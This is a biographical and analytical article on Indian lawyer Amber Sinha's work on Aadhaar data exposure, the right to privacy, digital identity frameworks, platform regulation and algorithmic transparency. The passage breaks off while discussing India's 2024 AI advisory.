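# Amber Sinha: a career in law, digital rights and AI policy

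## Legal training and privacy research at the Centre for Internet and Society

Amber Sinha is an Indian lawyer and researcher who works on privacy, digital identity and the regulation of artificial intelligence. Since December 2025 he has been Executive Director of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of more than 60 organisations that campaign on digital rights. Before that he spent years at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) in India, which he eventually ran.

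Sinha studied law and humanities at the National Law School of India University in Bengaluru, according to the Mozilla Foundation, which later gave him a fellowship. According to *Amber Sinha*, an author page from his book publisher, Rupa Publications, he worked as a corporate lawyer before turning to public policy and has taught at the same law school and at Christ University, also in Bengaluru. Neither biography gives a degree title, a firm or any dates.

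The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) is a non-profit research organisation with offices in Bengaluru and New Delhi. It studies the internet and digital technology, including disability access, intellectual property, telecoms reform and privacy. The date Sinha joined is uncertain, but he was writing for CIS by January 2016, when it published *A Critique of Consent in Information Privacy*, an essay he wrote with Scott Mason. An undated CIS staff profile, *Amber Sinha*, lists him as a Senior Programme Manager working on privacy, big data and cyber security.

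### Aadhaar and the 2017 report

Much of that work concerned Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which gives each enrolled resident a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The article *Dissent in the Aadhaar Judgement* recounts that the government set up the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) in 2009 to run the system, and that nationwide enrolment began in September 2010. Scroll.in reported that UIDAI's central database held the biometric scans of more than a billion people by May 2017.

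Government departments also copy Aadhaar numbers into their own records, outside UIDAI's central database. This practice, called seeding, lets them pay benefits straight into bank accounts and remove duplicate claimants. In March and April 2017, Sinha and his co-author Srinivas Kodali looked for these copies.

People had already been posting examples of exposed Aadhaar numbers on Twitter. In *Information Security Practices of Aadhaar (or lack thereof)*, Sinha and Kodali (2017) wanted to document the further danger of financial fraud, so they picked welfare schemes whose databases would also have to hold bank details. They chose four portals from government sites that search engines had indexed, and took the totals below from the portals' own published figures.

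| Portal | Run by | Purpose | Aadhaar numbers | Bank accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Social Assistance Programme (NSAP) | Ministry of Rural Development | Pensions and other support for the old, widowed and disabled | 15.9 million | 9.4 million |
| National Rural Employment Guarantee (NREGA) | Ministry of Rural Development | At least 100 days of paid work a year for rural households | 109.6 million | 82.4 million |
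| NREGA payment reports | State of Andhra Pradesh | Tracks work and payments under the same scheme in the state | 11.3 million | 7.7 million |
| Chandranna Bima | State of Andhra Pradesh | Insurance for informal workers against death or disability | 20.6 million registered workers | No total given |

Finding the records took no special skill. On each site, the authors started from a public dashboard and followed its links down through state, district and village to records of individual people. A typical NREGA entry listed the worker's job card number, Aadhaar number, bank or post office account number and days worked. Chandranna Bima's entries included caste and mobile number. The authors took screenshots and screen recordings, noted web addresses and times, and copied the sites with the program httrack to judge what search engines could have picked up. They wrote that they had downloaded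 only enough data to demonstrate the problem.

Some portals masked part of the data, but badly. Chandranna Bima hid the first five digits of each Aadhaar number on screen but left the database files open to download. Different sites hid different digits, so anyone with two of the databases might piece together the full number. The finding that soon caused trouble concerned the NSAP site, where changing "nologin" to "login" in the web address showed the unmasked details without a password.

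Sinha and Kodali estimated that the four portals had disclosed 130–135 million Aadhaar numbers and about 100 million bank account numbers. In a later clarification, they broke down the Aadhaar figure into 109.8 million from NREGA, 6.4 million from NSAP and 20.6 million from Chandranna Bima, for a total of 136.7 million, slightly above the published range. The sum omits the Andhra Pradesh payments portal, probably because its workers already appear in the national count. The NSAP figure is harder to explain, because the report lists 15.9 million Aadhaar numbers for that portal. Using that number would raise the total above 146 million. The report's text does not break down the bank figure, but the accounts in its table add up to 99.5 million, perhaps with some Andhra Pradesh workers counted twice. All these counts come from the portals' own figures for the records they held. Nobody checked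 that every record was reachable, so the estimate is best read as the scale of the exposure rather than the number of records seen.

Sinha and Kodali first blamed the departments, because they had chosen to publish the data. Under a 2012 national data policy, departments were supposed to classify their data as open, sensitive or restricted, but they were not doing so, and the policy did not explain how to secure sensitive or restricted data. Sinha and Kodali were harsher on UIDAI, arguing that it had pushed other bodies to add Aadhaar numbers to their databases while taking little responsibility for what happened to the numbers afterwards. Section 29(4) of the Aadhaar Act 2016 forbids publishing Aadhaar numbers, but they thought it implausible that UIDAI could in good faith have relied on one provision to deter misuse across a project of that size. They also pointed out that UIDAI had set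 no standards on the matter when it drew up its regulations in late 2016.

### UIDAI's letter and the argument over "leaks"

CIS published the report on 1 May 2017. The Wire covered it the same day in *130 Million Aadhaar Numbers Were Made Public, Says New Report* (2017), and Gupta (2017) followed on 2 May with *Govt may have made 135 million Aadhaar numbers public*. Both quoted the estimate in its original wording, in which the numbers had "leaked". UIDAI's first public response was that its own database had not been breached, as a senior official said in Firstpost's *Aadhaar numbers of 135 mn Indians may have leaked, claims CIS report*.

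The report had never alleged such a breach. On 16 May CIS released an updated version with a clarification at the front, which agreed with UIDAI that the central database was intact. The new version replaced "leaks", which the original had used 22 times, with "public disclosure". It called this disclosure or publication illegal, because the departments had deliberately put the data online without access controls. PTI's *UIDAI puts posers to CIS over Aadhaar data leak claim* (2017) quoted unnamed observers who saw an apparent flip-flop. That criticism is only partly fair. The original already had a paragraph explaining that these were not leaks of confidential data, but it still used the word throughout, including in the sentence newspapers were most likely to quote.

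UIDAI wrote to CIS the next day. Singh (2017) described the letter in the Times of India article *Provide hacker details, outfit that claimed data leak told*. UIDAI argued that only someone with authorised login details, or someone who had hacked the site, could access the NSAP data, and it asked CIS to help bring those responsible to justice. It also asked how much data CIS had downloaded, who else had it, and which machines it was stored on, so that investigators could examine them. CIS had until 30 May to reply. The letter cited section 70 of the Information Technology Act 2000, which protects designated computer systems and carries up to ten years' rigorous imprisonment. It also cited penalties in sections 36, 38 and 39 of the Aadhaar Act. It is not obvious how section 70 could apply to a rural development ministry website, particularly when UIDAI was insisting that nobody had broken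 into its own system.

The legal dispute was over whether changing one word in a web address counted as hacking. CIS argued in its clarification of 16 May that the hacking provisions require access without the owner's permission, whereas here the owners had published the data, search engines had indexed much of it, and no password or other control protected it. If viewing such data required explicit permission, anyone who visited a government website without asking first would be a criminal. UIDAI's argument has some merit, because the NSAP page masked the details for ordinary visitors, which suggests that somebody meant to restrict them, even if the site did nothing to enforce the restriction. But that argument applies only to NSAP, which supplied 6.4 million of the 136.7 million numbers in the paper's own breakdown, so most of the finding would have stood even if UIDAI had been entirely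 right.

The two sides also disagreed about harm. UIDAI maintained that an Aadhaar number was no real threat to its holder, because nobody could misuse it without the holder's biometrics. But the fraud that most worried Sinha and Kodali does not require biometrics. A caller pretends to be from the bank and sounds more convincing because they know the victim's Aadhaar and account numbers. Sinha and Kodali knew of no case in which anyone had suffered a loss, and they stressed in their second, undated clarification that the report pointed only to a possibility.

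CIS also had to defend its decision to print the portals' addresses. It said it had warned the departments and UIDAI beforehand, and had published only after checking that all the data was masked or gone. The report does not fully match this account, since it still refers to portals "which continue to host sensitive data".

Others saw the letter as part of a pattern. Global Voices' *Is India's Aadhaar System an Instrument for Surveillance* (2017) noted that earlier in 2017 UIDAI had accused Sameer Kochhar, chairperson of the Skoch Group think tank, of violating the Aadhaar Act with a video about the system's weaknesses. Pahwa (2017), writing on the technology news site Medianama, called the letter to CIS a case of "shoot the messenger". Pranesh Prakash, then CIS's policy director, told Medianama that CIS was waiting for an official copy before deciding what to do. It is unclear how the dispute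 ended, as there seems to be no published record of a reply from CIS, a prosecution, or UIDAI withdrawing its allegation.

### The Puttaswamy judgment and Sinha's essay on it

Meanwhile, the Supreme Court was about to decide whether Indians had a constitutional right to privacy. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired High Court judge, had petitioned the court in 2012 to strike down Aadhaar, which then had no statute behind it. In 2015 the Attorney General, Mukul Rohatgi, argued that the constitution guaranteed no right to privacy. He relied on *M P Sharma* (1954) and *Kharak Singh* (1962), in which benches of eight and six judges had denied such a right. Smaller benches had since recognised one, but a smaller bench cannot overrule a larger one, so the question went to nine judges. On 24 August 2017 they held unanimously, in six opinions running to 547 pages, that privacy is a fundamental right.

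The following month, Sinha examined the ruling in *The Fundamental Right to Privacy*, three short papers for CIS on the sources, structure and scope of the right.

In the first paper, Sinha examines where the judges found a right to privacy in a constitution that never mentions one. They derived it from human dignity and personal liberty, both of which Article 21 protects, and drew support from foreign case law and India's treaty commitments. All but one of them also called privacy a natural right, which people have whether or not a constitution grants it; Justice Chelameswar located its source in the constitution but agreed that it is inalienable. Sinha thought the ruling's most important legacy might be that the judges grounded privacy in the whole of Part III, the chapter on fundamental rights, and not only in Article 21, so that it also supports freedom of speech, religion and association.

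In the second paper, Sinha addresses the government's argument that privacy was too vague to be a right. He compares several ways of classifying privacy and sets aside the legal scholar Daniel Solove's, which sorts it by type of harm. Sinha considers it a poor fit for a constitutional right because an intrusion violates the right whether or not the victim proves damage. He reads the judgment as dividing privacy into three parts. Spatial privacy belongs to the person rather than the place, so people still have it in a public street. Informational privacy means control over information about oneself. Decisional autonomy covers intimate choices such as reproduction, faith and diet.

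Informational privacy mattered most for his field. Government lawyers had argued that people who happily give their data to online services cannot then claim privacy. Sinha replied that this confuses privacy with secrecy, since a person can give informed consent to one use of their data and keep the right to object to others. He saw informed consent as the idea connecting the judges' opinions, and predicted that any data collection law that ignored it would be open to challenge. India was then debating its first general data protection law, and some proposals would have moved away from consent.

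The third paper is the most argumentative. Fundamental rights have limits, and Sinha asks what a law must satisfy before it can cut into this one. His answer follows from the first paper. If privacy rests on several articles, a law that restricts it must pass the test attached to each article it affects:

- Under Article 14, on equality, the law must not be arbitrary, which means disproportionate, excessive or manifestly unreasonable.
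- Under Article 19, which protects speech, assembly and association, the restriction must be reasonable and must serve a purpose on a fixed list. For speech the list has eight entries, among them state security, public order and defamation.
- Under Article 21 the procedure must be just, fair and reasonable.

Sinha then applied this reasoning to Aadhaar. A scheme that identifies people and pools their records may discourage them from speaking freely, and if it does, Article 19 applies. Defenders of Aadhaar usually argued that it served development or some other legitimate state interest. That defence might be enough under Article 21, but a general state interest is not one of the grounds on which Article 19 allows limits on speech. The argument depends on Aadhaar actually discouraging speech, which Sinha suggested but did not try to prove.

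Sinha acknowledged that the judges had left the hardest question open. An earlier case, *Gobind* (1975), had required a "compelling state interest" and a narrowly drawn law, which is a much stricter test than reasonableness. Justice Sapre leaned towards the strict test and Justice Bobde towards the milder one, while Justice Chelameswar would have kept the strict test for the gravest privacy claims. The bench was answering a question of law without facts before it, so Sinha expected later cases to settle the matter.

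### Did the Supreme Court cite him?

According to Sinha's biographies at the Mozilla Foundation and Tech Policy Press, the Supreme Court of India and several government committees have cited his research "with appreciation". Neither biography identifies the research, the judgment or the committees.

The 2017 privacy judgment cites work from the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), but none of the pieces CIS listed in its statement on the ruling is by Sinha. They are an essay by Ashna Ashesh and Bhairav Acharya on privacy in classical Hindu law, one by Vidushi Marda and Acharya on privacy in Islamic law, and an article by Acharya in the *Economic and Political Weekly*. *Fundamental Right to Privacy*, a CIS retrospective from four years later, credits the same three writers and mentions Sinha for his essay about the judgment.

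The other candidate is the ruling on Aadhaar itself, which five judges gave on 26 September 2018. Justice Chandrachud was the only dissenter, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others*. The Hindu reported that one of his main points was that once departments seed the Aadhaar number into every database, it links separate stores of information, and anyone with access can reconstruct a profile of a person's life. Sinha and Kodali had warned of much the same thing in May 2017, but the similarity doesn't show that the dissent cited their work, and neither biography mentions this judgment.

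The evidence that government committees cited Sinha is no stronger. CIS served on the Justice A. P. Shah Committee, a government group of experts on privacy, and Sinha wrote CIS's formal advice to a later committee, *Submission to the Committee of Experts on a Data Protection Framework* (Sinha, 2018). Advising a committee is different from being cited by it. The line in the biographies may still be accurate, since the 2018 judgment or a committee report could cite him, but no such citation of his own work has come to light.

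## Research on AI and digital identity, a book, and the directorship of CIS

By 2019 Sinha was managing CIS's programmes on digital identity, artificial intelligence, privacy and big data. The identity work grew most directly out of Aadhaar. Kenya, Jamaica and other countries were building national identity systems and facing similar objections in court, and CIS set out to write tests that anyone could apply to such a system.

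### Tests for a digital identity system

The project began in April 2019 with the question of which uses of digital identity are appropriate. Trikanad (2020) introduced the finished tests on the CIS blog and explained that the team soon found it could not answer this question without looking at the law and institutions behind the system. For example, how much harm a bank does by checking a customer's ID number might depend on whether the law limits what the bank can keep.

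CIS presented a working draft that year in Tunis at RightsCon, a digital rights conference, alongside drafts by partner organisations in Brazil and Kenya, according to CIS's *The Appropriate Use of Digital Identity*. The final version, *Governing ID: A Framework for Evaluation of Digital Identity* (2020), by Bhandari, Trikanad and Sinha, has 15 questions in three groups. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, funded it.

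Under the "rule of law" tests, the system must rest on a proper statute passed by the legislature, not just an executive order. People must be able to find the law and foresee its effects, and it must be precise enough to limit officials' discretion. It must also name who may use the ID and for what, and give people a hearing before anyone deactivates their ID or refuses them a benefit. The authors drew heavily on Indian experience for these tests. Under the original Aadhaar Act, only UIDAI could start a prosecution, so people whose data had been misused could not. The authors also wanted the body that stores the data to be separate from the one that regulates the system, citing Justice Chandrachud's dissent in the Aadhaar case.

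The "rights based" tests assess whether an ID system is proportionate. A government must show that its goal is legitimate, that the system would further it, that no less intrusive method would work equally well, and that the burden on people is not excessive. Bhandari and colleagues accept that a government may be able to justify a more invasive ID in a country where many people live on state payments and corrupt middlemen take a share.

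They are firmer about compulsion, and argue that nobody should lose a benefit for lack of one particular ID. Biometric matching is probabilistic, and fingerprints wear down with age and manual work, so some people will always fail the check. These two positions are in tension. The countries with the best case for an invasive ID are also the ones where a failed fingerprint check does the most damage. If people can use other documents, as the authors recommend, some of the fraud that justified the biometric system may move to those documents.

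The "risk based" tests sort the uses of an ID by the harm they can do. A regulator would ban uses that are always harmful (such as predatory credit scoring), leave harmless ones alone, and attach conditions to the rest. It would also consider how severe and how likely each risk is. A well-protected central store of biometrics might never leak, but a leak would be very serious because people can't change their fingerprints. For the highest risks, the regulator needs the power to suspend a use. In Estonia, for example, the government moved to disable security certificates after a flaw came to light in about 750,000 ID cards in 2017.

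In his essay on the Puttaswamy judgment, Sinha had put informed consent at the centre of privacy and rejected a classification based on harm. The framework keeps consent but describes a rights-based approach as insufficient by itself and calls for more "paternalistic" regulation. This is more a change of emphasis than a contradiction, because a regulator can use harm to decide what to police without making harm part of the definition of the right.

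### The Kenyan case

Sinha then applied the tests to Kenya's Huduma Namba programme, formally the National Integrated Identity Management System. The government intended it as a single source of information about every citizen and resident. CIS credits Sinha with researching and writing *Governing ID: Kenya's Huduma Namba Programme* (2020), the fourth case study in the series.

The programme had a basis in statute, but Sinha found a problem with it under the first test. Parliament had created the programme by adding a section to the Registration of Persons Act through an 86-page miscellaneous amendments act that changed more than fifty laws at once. Petitioners challenging the programme in the High Court called this an obfuscatory tactic. Sinha concluded that the amendments act failed the "quality of law" requirement, because legislatures should use such acts only for minor, uncontroversial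 changes. A fuller law, the Huduma Bill 2019, was still out for public consultation, so he applied most of the remaining tests to the bill.

His best argument concerns mission creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes nobody originally approved. To pass the test for mission creep, the law must spell out what the ID is for. The High Court had ruled in early 2020 that it did, because the purposes were identification and verification. Sinha disagreed, arguing that those words describe what every identity system does and would cover any use of it. To limit the system, a law would have to list particular uses. The bill did list some mandatory ones, but it left the list open to additions, did not mention voluntary uses, and connected every government agency that delivers a public service to the central database.

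The court's reading might still stop officials from mining the register for patterns, since that is neither identification nor verification, although Sinha was unsure whether the ruling confined the data to verification. But it doesn't limit who may demand the number or in return for what, and an ID usually spreads through such demands.

The bill did badly on most of the other tests too:

| Question | Sinha's finding |
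|---|---|
| Does the law have a legitimate aim? | Yes |
| Does it define the data the state will collect? | Only in part. It covers fingerprints "and any other biometric data", plus loosely defined records from individual services |
| Does it regulate use by private companies? | No. It is unclear whether they may use the ID at all |
| Can people opt out or have their data deleted? | No |
| Does an independent regulator oversee the system? | No. The official leading the committee that runs it would also set up the complaints process |
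| Does Kenya have a national data protection law? | Yes, since 2019, but the authority that would enforce it did not yet exist |

Sinha looks generous on the one test he found the bill clearly passed. The aims he accepted as legitimate included assigning Huduma Namba numbers and issuing identity documents, which is close to the circularity he criticised in the court's account of the programme's purposes. The bill could probably have passed the test on its other aims, such as more efficient public services.

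The study is also much stronger on legal texts than on what happened to people. In his desk research, Sinha found no clear accounts of whether failures of the system shut anyone out, so he reasoned instead from figures on electricity supply and mobile coverage. He did note that the bill did too little for Somalis, Nubians and women, who already had difficulty registering.

The High Court halted the programme until Kenya had an "appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework". *An Evaluation Framework for Digital ID*, a post based on the CIS work on the website of the Open Government Partnership, an international transparency initiative, describes the court as "echoing" one of the tests. The court was more likely applying the same established principle as CIS, that a law restricting rights must be clear, than drawing on CIS's work. A draft of the framework had circulated since 2019, but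 there is no sign that the judges used it. CIS put the case study online on 2 March 2020, after the ruling.

Sinha kept working on the subject after the framework was finished. In December 2021 he spoke about identity systems that put people at risk, in a Freedom Online Conference session on the lessons of Afghanistan.

### Sentiment analysis and the police

Some of his research on AI in these years reflected the same concern about state power. He and Hans Varghese Mathews wrote *Use of sentiment analysis by law enforcement*, and CIS posted its technical appendix in May 2020. Sentiment analysis software classifies text by the attitude or emotion it expresses, for example labelling a social media post as angry or approving.

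Mathews and Sinha analysed its "scrutability for juridical purposes", or how far people can examine the workings of such a system when its output has legal consequences. Scrutability differs from accuracy, since a program could classify nearly every post correctly and still leave a judge unable to check how it classified the post at issue in a case. Much of Sinha's later work on algorithmic transparency addressed the same problem.

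Sinha also joined the steering committee of ABOUT ML, an initiative to develop and test ways of documenting machine learning systems.

### *The Networked Public*

Rupa published Sinha's first book, *The Networked Public: How Social Media Changed Democracy*, in 2019. In a deliberative democracy, citizens and their representatives are supposed to exchange reasons as well as count votes. The book, which is mainly about India, starts from the question of what useful part people can play in such a democracy if misinformation can so easily manipulate their political beliefs.

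Sinha first examines the history of misinformation and then the biases that make people susceptible to it. He next considers how the design and governance of digital platforms affect people's behavior on them, and finally how political targeting has changed as parties and campaigns have gained access to more data about voters. He concludes that the public can be irrational and gullible, but that mob violence and the spread of fake news are symptoms of deeper social problems and products of the technology people use. Teaching people to spot false stories would therefore address only part of the problem.

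He developed the point about platforms in an essay, *Beyond Public Squares, Dumb Conduits, and Gatekeepers*, which the Indian organisation IT for Change published in November 2020 and CIS reposted in 2021. Sinha argues that platforms introduced a commercial filter of their own, although early enthusiasts had hoped social media would free readers from newspaper editors with commercial and political interests. A like or a click often reflects a passing or tentative opinion, but the feed treats it as a settled preference and supplies more of the same, so the opinion hardens before the person has heard the other side.

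The evidence he gives for this is mixed, as he partly admits. He cites research by Bakshy and others on American Facebook users, which compared the news people saw with a random selection. Three filters (their friends, the feed algorithm and their own choices) together cut exposure to news that challenged their politics by more than 25 per cent for conservatives and close to 50 per cent for liberals. Sinha objects to this baseline because nobody has ever had a random, unbiased selection of news. He also mentions evidence that people who rely only on mainstream media are more likely to be stuck in an ideological bubble, and says there is little research on India. The figures also combine all three filters, so they don't show how much of the narrowing the algorithm caused. They cannot establish his account of opinions hardening, though it is plausible.

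### What kind of thing is a social media platform?

The essay's main purpose was legal. Many countries give internet companies "safe harbour", which protects them from liability for what users post, on the grounds that they are "dumb conduits" that merely carry other people's speech. Sinha thought this no longer described companies that rank, recommend and personalise nearly everything their users see. He distinguished systems that choose what each user sees from features such as Twitter's character limit, which shapes how people write but was not, in his view, enough to defeat safe harbour.

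He took three possible replacements from the legal scholar Kate Klonick, and found problems with each:

- A platform could be like a company town, a privately owned place where the owner must respect free speech as the state would. This would protect users from unfair removal, but it could also make misinformation and hate speech much harder to remove.
- It could be like a common carrier such as a broadcaster, which stays private but owes the public equal access. Courts have justified these duties by the scarcity of radio frequencies, by a company's control of a bottleneck, or by the invasiveness of the medium. Somebody would have to show that one of these reasons applies to social media.
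- It could be like a newspaper editor, whose choices count as protected speech. But a company that claims an editor's rights has trouble also claiming to be a mere conduit.

Since no metaphor fitted, Sinha proposed separate rules for a platform's different roles. Rules for internet service providers could ignore content, while social networks would have their own rules. A draft Indian rule of 2018 proposed heavier duties for companies with more users. Sinha doubted that this was a good test, because a small business with little money can have a great many users. He suggested that turnover might be a better guide.

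He was also wary of simply making platforms liable for harmful posts. A company that has 24 hours to judge a complaint and faces a penalty for getting it wrong will tend to delete the post without looking closely. He favoured "meta-regulation", in which the regulator sets public-interest objectives and companies draft their own codes of conduct to meet them. The drafters would have to consult the public. The regulator would then approve the code and respond to failures first with advice and warnings, then with compulsory audits, and finally with fines.

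The weak point is the regulator Sinha proposes, because he does not explain what would keep it independent of the government. It would approve the industry's codes and act as educator, ombudsman, judge and enforcer. Yet he criticised Germany's hate speech law because a federal office decides which self-regulatory bodies to recognise, which compromises their independence. *Governing ID* had been much stricter about conflicts of interest in public bodies.

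Sinha also wrote a paper on sexist online harassment as a form of censorship for a project by IT for Change and the Brazilian organisation InternetLab. Treating harassment this way complicates the usual free speech argument against regulation, because harassment can also drive people out of public debate.

### Executive Director of CIS

Sinha became Executive Director some time between mid-2019 and November 2020. According to *Centre for Internet and Society*, an archive page from The Sunil Abraham Project, CIS co-founder Abraham ran the organisation from 2008 until mid-2019, although Mozilla's *Welcoming Sunil Abraham* had announced that he would start full time in Berlin in January 2019. The later limit assumes that nobody has since updated the author's note to the November 2020 essay, which gives Sinha's title as executive director. The author's note for his 2019 book still described him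 as managing programmes. It is unclear whether anyone else held the post in between. His CIS profile doesn't settle the date, because it still gave his title as Senior Programme Manager even while listing items he uploaded in March 2022.

As director, he led programmes on privacy, identity, AI, cybersecurity and free speech. According to an old Mozilla Foundation profile, he also sat on the CIS board and was an alternate board member of the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and civil society groups.

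Under Sinha, CIS covered far more than his own research. The highlights in its annual report for 2020–21 include studies of domestic workers and delivery workers on digital platforms, a comparison of the privacy policies of Indian states' COVID-19 apps, and what CIS called the largest study of web blocking in India. Researchers on the web blocking study tested six internet providers and found that they did not all block the same sites. Other people wrote these studies, and the report does not describe Sinha's role in them. His own entries are his book and the paper on harassment. Around 35 news articles cited CIS that year.

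Sinha left CIS in June 2022 and became a Senior Fellow at Mozilla the same year, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellow, Trustworthy AI*. Neither that profile nor his Tech Policy Press biography gives a reason for his leaving. By June 2024, Tanveer Hasan A K, formerly of the Wikimedia Foundation, was Executive Director, according to Krishna's *CIS Team*. CIS stopped all its programme work on 1 May 2025, citing regulatory changes.

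## Fellowships and writing on algorithmic transparency

Between CIS and EDRi, Sinha held several overlapping posts, most of which left him time to write. The main one was a Mozilla fellowship in trustworthy AI, which the Mozilla Foundation dates to 2022–2024. Mozilla announced its first group of these fellows on 1 March 2022, so Mozilla probably chose him while he was still running CIS.

He was also a fellow at Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy. His byline there listed him as a fellow in March 2024 and as a contributing editor by November 2025. According to EDRi's *Welcoming our new Executive Director Amber Sinha* (2025), he had also been Director of Research at Uganda's Pollicy Data Institute, a feminist collective of technologists, data scientists, creatives and academics. EDRi gives no dates for that job.

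Tech Policy Press also lists advisory roles with ONE AI, the OECD's network of AI experts, and on the Reference Panel of the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities. He had probably joined the panel by mid-2022, since an old Mozilla profile that gives his CIS title mentions it. It is unclear what he did for either group.

### Knowing Without Seeing

Sinha's Mozilla project, Knowing Without Seeing, continued his CIS work on algorithmic transparency. That work included *Towards Algorithmic Transparency* (Radhakrishnan and Sinha, 2020), a policy brief supported by Google and Facebook, and his study of sentiment analysis that year, which dealt with whether courts could examine such software.

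Mozilla describes the project as a search for solutions that "privilege comprehension over mere access to information". A bank could publish all of its lending software without helping a rejected customer understand the decision. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023), also at Mozilla, took a similar view in *AI Transparency in Practice*, calling transparency meaningful when it gives particular people information they can understand and act on. Sinha's contribution was to look to administrative law for a standard of meaningful transparency.

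The fellowship was also meant to produce an open-access publication on "post facto adequation" as a regulatory tool. Mozilla does not define the term, and Sinha does not use it in the three essays he wrote for the series. The closest idea in them is a rule that systems too opaque to interpret directly must "flag sufficient information for independent human assessment to verify the machine's inferences". This information could include the input data, the type of model and the factors that probably influenced the result. Adequation means making one thing match another, so the term plausibly refers to a person checking, after the machine gives its answer, whether adequate reasons support it, though Sinha does not give this definition himself.

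### Why public administration?

The essays came out between 31 January and 14 February 2024. Sinha starts *Anatomy of Administrative Law* by dismissing fears of human extinction from AI as hype about "essentially statistical models". He mentions a survey in which half of more than 700 researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 per cent or more. He gives no real reason to think they were wrong, since we can't tell what a system can do from the fact that it is a statistical model. But his proposal doesn't depend on this, because an opaque decision is a problem for a loan applicant whatever the long-term risks are.

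In his analogy, people now hand decisions to software much as legislatures hand power to agencies that voters did not elect and whose workings they can barely see. Administrative lawyers have long tried to hold those agencies to account despite deliberate secrecy, technical complexity, institutions designed to avoid scrutiny, and disclosures that nobody can understand. People who study algorithms are familiar with the same problems.

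Sinha takes from this field four questions for anyone designing a transparency rule:

- Why is openness needed? Sinha values it partly for its own sake, so that nobody has to prove each time that it will serve some policy goal.
- What should people see? Freedom of information laws mostly cover documents that already exist, which he calls the laziest approach. A duty to give reasons makes officials create a record.
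- When should they see it? It could be before a decision, on request, during a dispute or long afterwards, as when the authorities tell someone that they were under surveillance.
- Who is it for? A claimant and an expert auditor need different information.

### Reasons for a refused benefit

In *A Public Administration Route to Algorithmic Transparency II*, Sinha sets the threshold for public bodies at the duty to give reasons. English judges were slow to impose this duty but came to require reasons where fairness demanded them. Having to write down their reasons makes officials more careful and gives courts something to review. Giving reasons also shows respect for the person affected.

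The reasons must be clear enough for a reader to understand how the decision-maker settled the main points in dispute, and they must rest on relevant considerations. Sinha gives the example of the Home Secretary who set a 15-year sentence for the two boys who murdered James Bulger. The court overturned the decision because the Home Secretary had taken into account public petitions, which were irrelevant. Courts are much less willing to second-guess how much weight an official gives to a relevant factor.

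A public body should therefore delegate discretion to an algorithm only if the system can support this kind of reasoning. If the model is simple enough, as a decision tree is, the contract can require the supplier to prepare explanations before anyone uses the system. With more complex models, the explanation has to come afterwards, when someone asks.

Suppose a welfare office uses software to screen disability pension claims, and the software recommends refusing one. If the software is a decision tree, the official can follow the branches and tell the claimant that his declared income is over the limit. The claimant can then produce a payslip to show that the figure is wrong.

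A neural network has no such branches to follow. Under Sinha's rule, it must show the official the data it used and the factors that probably mattered, such as irregular bank deposits and three changes of address. The official then checks these factors against the pension law. The deposits may be evidence of income, but the changes of address have nothing to do with disability or need. The official should reject a recommendation that depends on the address changes, decide the claim again and write down reasons that the claimant can challenge on appeal.

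Sinha points to a method by Guestrin and others that uses a much simpler model to approximate a complex model's behaviour around a single decision. It can expose a system that scores well in testing by relying on the wrong features. But the approximation can be wrong about what drove a decision, and the official would then be signing reasons that were not the real ones. The safest answer is for the official to decide the case independently, which uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. Sinha concedes in a footnote that human review raises serious questions about businesses that sell automation.

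Coglianese and Lehr (2019) ask for less than Sinha, arguing that it can be enough to explain an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. The claimant would learn nothing about the changes of address from such an explanation. Agarwal, writing about Indian law, is closer to Sinha. He argues that using AI does not automatically make a decision unreasoned, and tries to identify which models can meet the legal standard.

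### From public bodies to private lenders

In *A Public Administration Route to Algorithmic Transparency, Part III*, Sinha accepts that his reasons for making the state explain its decisions do not carry over to companies. He uses the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, to extend his argument to them, because it classifies some uses of AI, such as loan scoring, as high-risk whether a public body or a company is responsible.

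Article 13 of the proposal required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Sinha points out that researchers do not agree on what "interpretable" means, and suggests that the duty to give reasons could settle it. Article 14 required human supervisors who understand a system's limits and can override it. He compares this to the rule that officials must exercise their own discretion and not follow a policy blindly. Turning a person's circumstances into data always loses something, and the supervisor's job includes noticing what the model leaves out.

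He therefore makes much the same demands of companies. Their systems must be interpretable enough for the company to give reasons for a decision or, failing that, must flag enough information for a person to check it. The systems must also be designed so that a supervisor can verify their decisions independently.

The relevance test works less well for a refused loan than for a refused pension. Pension law sets out which facts count. Apart from discrimination law, there are usually no similar rules for banks, and if the purpose is to predict repayment, anything that predicts it is arguably relevant, including the applicant's postcode.

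Article 13 of the draft Act would have given the explanation to the bank and not the borrower, because "user" in the draft meant the organisation operating the system. Sinha wants the bank to pass its reasons on to the borrower, as a public body would, but he doesn't identify a law that would require this.

### Is understanding enough?

The project's name reverses the title of *Seeing without knowing*, in which Ananny and Crawford question the idea that people who can see inside a system also know how it works and can govern it. They set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and ask whether opening a "black box" would ever be enough.

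Sinha has a good answer on how to understand algorithmic decisions, because he asks for reasons rather than access to the software's inner workings, but he offers less on how to govern them. The reason for each refusal may look sensible even when the software refuses one caste twice as often as another, and only someone comparing many cases would notice. He says audits can help explain a system's wider effects, but leaves them out of his recommendations.

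*Transparent to whom* (2018) raises a related objection, that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Sinha's question about who transparency is for shows that he saw the problem. Yet in his scheme, an employee of the organisation that needs checking does most of the checking. A court is more independent, but it hears only from people who appeal.

Some scholars doubt that administrative law is ready for this role. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, and calls for a rethink of how administrative law handles algorithmic harm. Robodebt gives Sinha some support. The scheme relied on a simple calculation that averaged people's annual income over fortnights, and it often billed them for debts they did not owe. Printing that calculation on every notice would probably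 have exposed the mistake sooner, though someone with authority would still have had to stop the scheme.

### India's AI advisory and the long wait for a law

Sinha's next subject was an advisory that India's IT ministry issued on 1 March 2024, two weeks after the last essay. It told platforms to get the ministry's "explicit permission" before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to prevent bias and threats to elections, and label synthetic media. The minister of state for IT, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had recently said that Google's Gemini broke the law in its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Modi was a fascist.

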